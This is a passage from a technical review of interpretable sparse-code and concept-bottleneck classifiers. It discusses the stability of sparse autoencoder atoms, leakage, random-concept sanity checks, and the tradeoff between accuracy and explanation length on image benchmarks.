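2. Compare the residual only with the atoms of the current category's children, using absolute cosines.
3. Add a candidate, refit all coefficients on the path and update the residual.
4. Keep the B partial paths with the shortest residuals, and continue from each of them one level down.

The main experiments used values of B between 8 and 32. Keeping several paths limits the effect of a wrong choice near the root, which would otherwise make every later step worse.

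The theory behind HCEP assumes that all descendants of a category lie in a cone around it and that the cones of siblings don't overlap. Categories can be placed this way if the cones' angles shrink from each level to the next by more than half and at least in proportion to the number of children. Each difference atom must also be perpendicular to the parent, and the children must be evenly spread around the parent. For a tree with L levels and b children per category, this takes at least L + b − 1 dimensions. WordNet has 14 levels and at most 25 children per category, so 38 dimensions would be enough, far fewer than CLIP's 768.

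Nguyen and colleagues report that CLIP's ImageNet embeddings roughly match this description, with well-separated branches and differences between child and parent that are nearly perpendicular to the parent. Part of the perpendicularity follows from the construction. If a parent is exactly the average of its children, the differences add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent.

Their argument for recovery uses a condition due to Joel Tropp on a particular set of atoms S, rather than on the whole dictionary. The condition holds if, for every atom outside S, the absolute coefficients of its closest approximation by atoms in S sum to less than one. OMP then recovers every exact combination of the atoms in S.

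In the four-atom dictionary, the pair "striped animal" and "water" passes with 0.8, so OMP is guaranteed to recover it even though the coherence limit allows only one atom. "Stripes" and "animal" fail because "striped animal" is 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of the other, which sum to 1.4. The pair would pass if the search could not select "striped animal". HCEP gains its advantage in this way, by restricting the search to one branch. This removes competitors, so the largest sum cannot rise. Nguyen and colleagues prove only that in some cases the restricted search has the guarantee and ordinary OMP does not. They also assume that the search is already in the right branch and that there is no noise.

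The experiments support the idea. On artificial data with seven levels and three children per category, HCEP had higher precision (the share of selected atoms that were correct) and recall (the share of correct atoms that it selected) than OMP with the same dictionary. The same was true on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, where HCEP also outperformed a concept bottleneck model and a nearest-neighbour search down the tree on both measures. Its classification accuracy was about the same as that of the other interpretable methods, but it was the most accurate of them when each ImageNet class had only a few training images, such as 12 or 25.

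"Correct" here means that an atom lies on the path to the picture's class label. HCEP can only return paths, so it has an advantage on this test. The scores show that its explanations are consistent with the taxonomy, but not that they describe the individual picture. HCEP could not have included the fence in front of the snow leopard in its explanation. Any mistakes in the tree also carry over to its explanations, which is a concern for CIFAR-100, where a language model generated the tree.

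The tree doesn't remove every tie either. If a category has two children and its embedding is their plain average, the children's atoms are opposites. A coefficient of 1 for "cat" then fits as well as −1 for "dog". The search ranks atoms by absolute cosine, so it cannot separate the two at the bottom of the tree.

### Supports that shift under small changes

Near a tie, a small change in the input can replace half of the explanation. In the four-atom example, OMP picks "striped animal" first for the picture (0.8, 0.41, 0.1) and codes it as 0.49 "stripes" and 0.51 "striped animal". For (0.8, 0.39, 0.1), it picks "stripes" first and ends with 0.8 "stripes" and 0.39 "animal". The zebra score changes only slightly, from 2.01 to 1.99.

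In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for such shifts in language models. They took sentences of the form "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the atoms that a sparse autoencoder had activated on the noun were no longer active after the change. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so most of those atoms should have stayed active, with a few new ones for "yellow". The share that dropped out rose with each adjective, and the pattern was similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

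One possible cause was absorption, in which a specific atom replaces a general one, as "striped animal" might replace "animal". But autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost atoms at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also traced the lost atoms back through earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of them had been active earlier, and most of these had fallen to around their activation threshold when they dropped out. So the language model may still have used some of the missing information elsewhere, and part of the shift may be a real change in how it represents the noun. Either way, one harmless adjective would considerably change an explanation that lists active atoms.

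### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

A learned dictionary depends on the random seed that starts its training, whereas a text dictionary is the same every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 atoms on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Just 30 per cent of the atoms were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones.

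The share of atoms that reappear across runs varies a lot with the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. They counted an atom as found again if another run had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

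The unstable atoms mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to allow for their being active less often. The unstable atoms also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable atoms.

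As a group, the unstable atoms occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and nearly the same part in every run, so they were not just noise. In the four-atom example, "stripes" and "animal" span the same plane as "stripes" and "striped animal", so two runs could find the same plane but learn different atoms.

Dictionary size also changes the atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why with coloured shapes. A dictionary with atoms for three colours and three shapes needs two atoms to represent a blue square. If it has an atom for each of the nine combinations, it needs only one, so a larger dictionary trained for sparsity will favour the combinations, although they add no information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It broke down an atom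 for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether "Einstein" or "scientist" appears in an explanation can therefore depend on the dictionary size the developer chose.

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary would not be enough to determine which atoms explain an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses all the atoms can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but selects different sets of atoms for some inputs.

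### Reducing the ambiguity

Requiring non-negative coefficients eliminates the third zebra code, which has an odd negative coefficient on "animal". The other two codes and every mixture of them remain. The lasso then selects the first, whose coefficients add up to 1.05, compared with 1.3 for the second. The answer is now unique, but only because the compound atom gives a smaller total, just as "blue square" gives a shorter code than "blue" and "square".

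Allowing only positive coefficients is still worthwhile for text atoms, because it brought SpLiCE's concepts closer to human captions. But when the atoms are learned, Nelson and colleagues point out that autoencoders with this constraint often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which wastes up to half of the dictionary. Their design allows negative coefficients.

Grouping atoms helps with synonyms. If two atoms are identical, only the sum of their coefficients is fixed, so an explanation that shows one entry per group doesn't depend on how that sum is split. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) trains a group of atoms for each concept on CLIP embeddings. Non-negative OMP tended to select atoms from the same group together, even without access to the concept labels. The atoms within a group were nearly perpendicular, so their individual coefficients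 should be well determined too. Compounds are harder to group, because "striped animal" belongs with both "stripes" and "animal". Deleting redundant terms is simpler than grouping them, but it made GRACE's codes agree less well with human judgment.

The most drastic remedy is to make all atoms perpendicular, which reduces μ to zero and gives each reconstruction exactly one code. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) find the directions along which image embeddings vary most and rotate them so that each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones. They prove that if the concepts occur independently and most are weak in most images, the best rotation is unique, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. The independence condition often fails for real concepts, such as fur and whiskers, which tend to occur together.

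With 50 such atoms, the reconstructions were closer to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's were with a similar number of concepts. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the atoms for backgrounds, zero-shot accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background in Waterbirds rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. But a perpendicular dictionary can't have more atoms than dimensions, and its codes are not strictly sparse.

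Choi and colleagues keep the overcomplete dictionary but train it more carefully. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the autoencoder's encoder with a non-negative lasso for every input, refits the selected coefficients without the lasso penalty, and then updates the dictionary. Another penalty pushes apart similar atoms that are active for the same input. Across two image models and two language models, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. The averages for six kinds of autoencoder were about 0.71 and 0.57. The best autoencoder nearly equalled ConSDL on atom similarity, but not on coefficient correlation.

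A single consistency score can mislead, as results for separate parts of the method show. With 12,288 atoms for CLIP, the lasso and refitting alone reached a cosine of 0.85, but 5,564 of the atoms were duplicates. Adding the extra penalty left one duplicate and lowered the cosine to 0.78. On the language model Pythia-160M, the lasso without refitting left 9,767 atoms that were never active, and the cosine was 0.29.

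ConSDL's greater consistency came with little loss in classification performance. When Choi and colleagues trained small classifiers on the five most useful atoms, ConSDL usually scored within a few points of the best autoencoder. However, it is slower to train, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

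## Whether an atom means what its name says

An atom that appears in every training run can still have the wrong name. The "zebra" score depends on the "stripes" coefficient by construction, but only testing can show whether that coefficient tracks stripes.

If an atom is correctly named "stripes", its coefficient should be high for pictures with stripes and low for pictures without them, and it should fall when someone removes the stripes from a picture. Researchers have mostly tested this on concept bottleneck models, because some datasets include human labels for the concepts, and on sparse autoencoders. Sparse-code classifiers have the same kind of final layer and often the same atoms, so they have most of the same problems.

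### How an irrelevant concept can give away the class

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats using only the concept "water". None of the pictures show water, so a person would label them all 0, and a classifier trained on those labels could only guess. But a model's scores are real numbers, and it might give every dog 0.10 and every cat 0.05, perhaps because it associates dogs with beaches. If the classifier computes 100z − 7.5 from the score z and predicts "dog" when the result is positive, it gets 2.5 for dogs and −2.5 for cats, and is always right. Its explanation for every dog would be "water". This is called leakage, because the score carries information about the class that the concept's name doesn't cover.

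Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage of this kind with handwritten digits. They removed all the fours and fives from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Then they froze it and trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts is always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. The scores still varied with the shape of the digit. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures differ most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

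Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in models that learn concepts and classes together, and suggested learning the concepts separately. The digit experiment shows that this isn't enough to prevent leakage, which occurred even though the first network never saw the odd and even labels. Sparse encoders such as OMP don't use class labels either, but that alone doesn't protect them from leakage.

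Learning everything together can make leakage much worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave a model only two of the concepts. A classifier using the true values of those two ranked a random "yes" example above a random "no" example 87.5 per cent of the time. A classifier using the model's scores for the same two concepts did so 99.9 per cent of the time, so the scores must have included information about the third concept.

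### Measuring leakage

If the true concepts are c, the model's scores ĉ and the class y, leakage is the information that the scores add about the class once the true concepts are known. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. In the example with dogs and cats, if both are equally common, the true "water" labels leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores leave none, so the leakage is 1 bit. To estimate it for a real model, one trains a classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and compares how uncertain their predictions are. This requires concept labels for every input. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data. It usually fell when they reduced the leakage, but some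 estimates came out negative, which is impossible for the quantity itself.

The most thorough audit so far concerns CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers to identify species from the annotators' concept labels alone. The best was right 37.5 per cent of the time, while common bottleneck models score above 70 per cent. The gap is very large, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because only one person labelled each photograph and real-valued scores can express degrees that yes-or-no labels can't.

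Much of the extra accuracy came from parts of the photograph unrelated to the concept. Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, then trained a linear classifier on the scores.

| Each concept score depends on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| a patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
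| a patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| a patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

The smallest patches can't show the shape of a wing, so part of the decline is expected. But between the first two rows, concept accuracy falls by 5 points and species accuracy by 29.

High concept accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an atom means what its name says. Developers usually train on one set of concept labels per species, so a photograph gets its species' leg colour as a label even if the legs are hidden. These labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score well above 82 per cent only by recognising the species and filling in its typical features.

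The model with 33-pixel patches did something similar. Saralajew and colleagues found that its scores peaked in the right place for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. Scores for the body, wings and tail often peaked on the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body. These labels therefore helped with body concepts, but scores for the tail and legs rarely peaked in the right place.

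Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model by blurring the body part that a concept refers to. For each concept, this variant gives its classifier a whole vector but shows the user a single score. The blurring lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases, and a user looking at the scores would have had little idea why.

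### Shuffling the concept labels

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a simpler test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. A rose may then get the labels of a truck. Because the shuffled labels contain no information about the pictures, a model that predicts through its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a bottleneck model that passes only yes-or-no values to its classifier fell from 62 per cent accuracy to 1 per cent, which is chance. The label-free concept bottleneck model of Oikarinen and colleagues scored 65.3 per cent with shuffled labels and 64.8 per cent with the real ones.

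To get this result, Park had to switch off the label-free model's filter, which normally drops concepts whose learned scores match CLIP's poorly. The filter would have removed every shuffled concept. The test therefore shows that the model's accuracy is no evidence that its usual concepts are meaningful, though it doesn't prove that they are meaningless.

Correcting the concepts by hand gave similar results. When Park set 50 of the 892 concepts to their correct values (according to CLIP), the yes-or-no model improved from 62.0 to 64.0 per cent, but the label-free model fell from 64.8 to 61.2 per cent, apparently because its classifier relied on details of the scores that the corrections removed.

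### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that not all leakage is a fault. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model restricted to a list that leaves out "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because its explanations use only the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's internal representation meets two conditions. It must keep whatever the input reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts, and it must keep the information about each listed concept in a known place, so that a user can correct the concept and get a sensible change in the prediction.

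In an experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model with only the named scores. Training included an extra penalty for wrong predictions when all 22 concepts had their true values. With that penalty, correcting concepts by hand still improved the predictions. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted concepts for each species were the same in both models, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

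This is a good argument for building accurate models that people can correct, but a weaker defence of the explanations, because the five largest weights don't show what the 500 unnamed scores add up to. In the dense ImageNet classifier of Wong and colleagues, the weaker features together mattered a good deal.

The unnamed scores at least have no misleading names. A sparse-code classifier could similarly give the residual its own entry in the explanation, so that readers can see how much of the score no atom accounts for. Class information hidden in the coefficient for "water" is worse, because readers cannot notice it.

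### Random words as concepts

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), a linear concept bottleneck model reached more than 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, when its concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs". It did equally well with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Its accuracy was almost the same with concepts that GPT-3 had written for the classes.

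A little algebra explains this. Take an embedding with two entries, x₁ and x₂, and a class score of x₁ + 2x₂. Suppose two concepts with arbitrary names have the scores

c₁ = x₁ and c₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Then 2.5c₂ − 0.5c₁ equals x₁ + 2x₂, so a classifier that uses only the concept scores can reproduce the original class score exactly. Similarly, d linearly independent concept scores can reproduce any linear classifier on a d-dimensional embedding, whatever the concepts are named.

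With fewer concepts than dimensions, the copy is partial. On average, k random directions in d dimensions capture a fraction k/d of the squared length of a classifier's weight vector. In 768 dimensions, 10 random concepts capture about 1 per cent, 100 capture 13 per cent, and 768 capture everything. Well-chosen concepts point in directions that separate the classes, so even a few can be useful. Their advantage over random concepts is therefore large when there are few concepts, and disappears as the number of concepts approaches the number of dimensions. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, which is more than the 2,048 dimensions of the image network's embeddings.

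Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, addressed this by counting the concepts that each class actually uses. Their number of effective concepts, or NEC, is

NEC = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_j 1[W_cj ≠ 0]

where C is the number of classes and 1[W_cj ≠ 0] is 1 if class c has a non-zero weight for concept j and 0 otherwise. A model with 1,000 classes and 30,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 30. Srivastava and colleagues compare models at the same low NEC, such as 5, where spreading the weight over hundreds of arbitrary concepts is impossible. They also take their concept labels from an object detector that has to locate each concept in the picture. Tapli and colleagues point out that this excludes concepts without a location, such as context.

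NEC doesn't suit sparse-code classifiers well, because with dense weights it runs into the thousands even if each explanation contains only nine atoms. Fixing the number of atoms per input gives a fairer comparison, but it is a weaker safeguard than a low NEC because the encoder can choose a different nine for every picture. The choice of nine atoms from the 4,523 in the ImageNet dictionary can carry up to 91 bits of information, and identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only 10. Even a short list of atoms with meaningless names can therefore encode the class. How much of this information a linear classifier can use depends on the dictionary, and only an experiment with random atoms can measure it.

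Tapli and colleagues put a small nonlinear network between the embedding and the concept scores to stop the concept layer from cancelling out. Random strings then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, from roughly 85 to 60 per cent. That is still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so the extra network makes the concepts matter more but doesn't eliminate leakage. Sparse encoders are also nonlinear, since different pictures get different atoms, so the cancellation argument doesn't apply to them exactly.

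Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. For each picture, they take the 100 best-matching concepts, turn the similarities into probabilities and compute the entropy. A low value means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is ln 100, about 4.61. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB the difference was much smaller, 4.31 against 4.55, even though people had chosen the bird concepts.

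### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The atoms of a sparse autoencoder get their names only after training, so there is no word list to replace with nonsense. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made parts of the autoencoder random. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 atoms on activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

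- a dictionary fixed at random directions, with a trained encoder
- an encoder fixed at random values, with a trained dictionary
- a dictionary that starts at random directions and can change, as long as each atom keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point

They used three common measures of quality. The interpretability test, which resembles that of O'Neill and colleagues, has a language model describe each atom and then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best atom predicts a property of a text, such as its topic or language. Causal editing replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

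| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Most of the close matches come from the version whose atoms could move, so these figures are less damaging than they look. Causal editing scored only 0.57 to 0.62 with the dictionary completely fixed, and 0.63 with the encoder fixed. In the fixed-encoder version, only about 30 per cent of the atoms had an interpretability score above 0.7. Sparse probing is the exception, because a completely random dictionary scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that, among tens of thousands of atoms, some will match almost any property by chance.

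"Random" is also misleading for the atoms that could move. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a meaningful direction perpendicular to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction is a strong resemblance. The interpretability and probing tests also depend only on when an atom is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in this version.

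The experiment shows that good scores on these measures don't prove that the dictionary contains the directions the language model uses. It doesn't settle whether trained atoms are meaningful, because the encoders may well have found real patterns in the text. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

Testing whether autoencoders recover the right atoms requires data with known atoms. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each input a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), even though their reconstructions accounted for about 67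 per cent of the variance.

When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent of them and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. So a good reconstruction can come from mostly wrong atoms, and a name for a rare concept deserves more suspicion than a name for a common one.

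TopK's success shows that the failure isn't inherent in sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit on active atoms, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That explanation is somewhat at odds with Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK dictionaries depend more on the random seed than ReLU ones do. Real activations may not be sums of independent directions.

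Image autoencoders raise similar doubts about the metrics. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. It adapted the description test to images by giving the language model captions of small patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although almost all the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs very well. This score did not correlate strongly with any standard metric, including another one designed to measure whether an atom stands for a single concept.

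In a small user study, the language model's scores correlated at 0.62 with people's scores. But the study covered two atoms and 14 usable images, and the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may come from the captioner and not the atom.

### Tests for a sparse-code classifier

Shuffling the atoms' names can't change a sparse-code classifier's accuracy, so a developer has to test whether the names help someone predict the coefficients. The developer can give a person or a language model an atom's name and a set of inputs, ask which inputs have a high coefficient for that atom, and repeat the test with the names shuffled. If the real names do no better than shuffled ones, they don't help explain the classifier's predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a control of this kind by shuffling the captions, and the average correlation fell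 from 0.35 to −0.01.

In the next test, the developer replaces the dictionary with the same number of random phrases or random directions and retrains the classifier, keeping the encoder and the number of atoms per input the same. It is best to do this at several explanation lengths, say 5, 10 and 50 atoms, because random atoms come closer to the original accuracy as explanations get longer. If they match it at the length users will see, the classifier's accuracy at that length is not evidence that the atoms mean what their names say.

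Collecting labels takes more work, but it is reasonable to start with a few dozen atoms that make large contributions. People should label individual inputs, since labels for whole classes have the problems found on CUB. They should also compare inputs within a class, such as snow leopards with and without a fence. Otherwise an atom that detects zoo animals could pass as "a fence". With enough labels, the developer can train a classifier on them directly. If the sparse-code classifier is far more accurate than the one trained on labels, its coefficients probably carry information missing from the names.

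A final test is to remove the concept from the input, not just the atom from the code. For example, one can blur the fence in a photograph, compute a new embedding and code, and check that the coefficient for "a fence" falls by more than it does after blurring an equally large area elsewhere. Near-synonyms need to be counted together, because the encoder may switch from "a fence" to "a cage" after a small change to the picture.

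## Accuracy and explanation length on images

Short explanations reduce accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the dataset. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured this for their method, CLIP-IP-OMP, on ImageNet and four other image datasets. For each of many explanation lengths, they encoded every image with that number of atoms and trained a linear classifier on the codes.

The table shows one short and one long code per dataset. The last column gives accuracies for the label-free concept bottleneck model, as listed by Tapli and colleagues and, for CIFAR-10, in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026). That model used other image networks, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

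| Dataset | Classes | Atoms in dictionary | Short code (%) | Long code (%) | Label-free model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 91.6 (9 atoms) | about 94 (30 atoms) | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 64 (about 10) | about 71 (30) | 65.1 |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,207 | 45.5 (11) | about 48 (30) | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,523 | 63 (9) | about 70 (50) | 72.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 208 | 43 (10) | about 75 (155) | 74.3 |

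On the first four datasets, around ten atoms give at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of the long code, but on birds they give less than 60 per cent. Bird species differ in small details, and ten atoms often describe features that several species share. For example, the model mistook a yellow-breasted chat for a chestnut-sided warbler. Both have a greenish-yellow back and a small, sparrow-like body, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that telling them apart takes more concepts. The number of classes can't explain the lower accuracy, since ImageNet has five times as many classes as the bird dataset.

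On Places365, by contrast, accuracy is low at every explanation length, and extra atoms hardly help. Some of the errors may be due to the labels. For example, the model classified an image labeled "clean room" as "operating room" based on "medical equipment", "sterile surfaces" and "a prep area", which Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider a perfectly reasonable answer.

### Against V-IP and the label-free model

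Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave all three methods the same concepts and plotted accuracy against explanation length. Over the whole curve, CLIP-IP-OMP did better than V-IP, the method that learns which questions to ask, on ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR-10. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-100, and V-IP did better on the bird dataset. With very few atoms, CLIP-IP-OMP did better on all five datasets.

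CLIP-IP-OMP reached similar accuracy to the label-free model with much shorter explanations on Places365 and both CIFAR datasets. Its accuracy was close on ImageNet but clearly lower on birds. It can match the label-free model's accuracy on birds, but only with explanations that are barely sparse, each using about 155 of its 208 atoms.

These comparisons depend on how explanation length is counted. Length is the number of selected atoms for CLIP-IP-OMP, the number of questions asked for V-IP, and the average number of non-zero weights per class for the label-free model. The label-free model therefore has a single point on the plot, while the others each have a curve.

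The items also differ in how easy they are to read. Each CLIP-IP-OMP atom has a coefficient and a weight, so an explanation with nine atoms contains 18 numbers. Each V-IP question has one answer, which in this experiment is the exact dot product between the image and the phrase. But the answers then go into a neural network, and no simple sum shows what each one contributed. The label-free model uses the same 30 or so concepts for every image of a class, so someone checking many tiger images needs to learn them only once.

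### Computing time

Encoding the 1.28 million ImageNet training images on a single graphics processor took about 6 hours with 10 atoms per image and about 40 hours with 50, or roughly 0.02 and 0.11 seconds per image. Using five times as many atoms takes nearly seven times as long because each step works with all the atoms selected so far.

Training took about 50 hours for the label-free model and about 4 days for V-IP on the same processor. The 50 hours are for one setting of the penalty that controls how many weights are non-zero, and finding a good setting usually takes several runs.

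Chattopadhyay and colleagues count only the encoding time for their own method, but they also trained each classifier for 1,000 passes over the codes, which adds nearly 5 hours at 17 seconds per pass. In total, a ten-atom model takes about 11 hours, far less than either rival. A fifty-atom model takes about 45 hours, close to the time for one run of the label-free model, but one encoding run with 50 atoms also produces the codes for every shorter length. The simpler encoder of Liang and colleagues is faster still.

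### What SpLiCE keeps and loses

Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE mostly without training a classifier. They rebuilt each embedding from its code and measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the result. With 20 to 35 atoms per image, accuracy stayed at 96 per cent on STL10, which has ten classes, and fell from 67 to 66 per cent on SUN397, a collection of scenes. It fell further on two collections of objects, from 90 to 86 per cent on Caltech101 and from 92 to 83 per cent on VOC2007. Bhalla and colleagues call this a minor drop, but that understates the nine-point loss on VOC2007.

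With 512 atoms, as many as the embedding has dimensions, SpLiCE no longer reduced accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.2 per cent with and without SpLiCE, and on CIFAR-100 it was slightly higher with SpLiCE (76.8 per cent against 75.0).

The reconstructions themselves were much worse than these accuracies suggest, often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions from random directions.

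For example, suppose the first entry of an embedding stands for dogs, the second for cats and the third for lighting. A picture of a dog is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the class names are (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0) for "cat". A code that keeps only the dog part gives (0.6, 0, 0). Its cosine with the original is 0.6, but its dot products with the class names are still 0.6 and 0, so the prediction is still "dog". A code that keeps only the lighting has a higher cosine, 0.8, but its dot products with both class names are 0, so it can't be used to distinguish dogs from cats.

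So reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many atoms a classifier needs. The error also depends on the version of CLIP. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same number of concepts, reconstructions were less accurate for a 768-dimensional CLIP model than for a 512-dimensional one.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared their phrases with an equal number of atoms learned from embeddings. When they used the reconstructions to match captions to photographs, phrases did best with short codes, but atoms learned from images did slightly better once the codes had more than 30 entries. That makes sense if the later atoms mostly add details that English has no short phrase for.

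Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on SpLiCE's output. On CIFAR-100 the score was 0.95 whether they used 3, 6, 23 or 117 atoms, against 0.97 for the original embeddings. These results are harder to use because the score is unlikely to be ordinary accuracy. *V2C-CBM* (2025), a paper on another concept bottleneck model, reports 87.5 per cent for a linear classifier on a larger version of CLIP, and CLIP-IP-OMP gets 64 per cent with about ten atoms. A score that stays the same between 3 and 117 atoms probably measures something easier than picking the right class out of 100.

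### The price compared with a dense probe

The fairest baseline for a sparse-code classifier is a dense probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings. The gap between the two is the accuracy a developer gives up for the explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't give this baseline, so their curves show how much accuracy is lost by shortening a code, but not how much is lost by using one in the first place.

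In PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings and have one language model describe the images that most activate each atom. A second model turns the descriptions into candidate phrases and scores the phrases for visibility and relevance. A greedy algorithm then picks the phrases whose text embeddings best reconstruct the images, and OMP computes the codes. PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38 per cent for the dense probe.

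The 0.4-point drop in accuracy is less impressive than it would be for a short explanation, because Gong and colleagues let OMP use at least 650 atoms per image, in a space of 768 dimensions. With that many independent atoms, the code is little more than a change of coordinates, so it should perform about as well as the embedding. The explanations they show to people list only the three largest contributions and leave out hundreds of others. The comparison is also inexact, because the baseline probe used CLIP's features from before their final projection into the space shared with text.

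Gong and colleagues also list several methods with the same, smaller version of CLIP, which makes the prices easier to compare.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB (birds) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 88.8 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Autoencoder atoms (Rao and colleagues) | 87.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 74.5 |
| VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues) | 88.6 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 73.7 |
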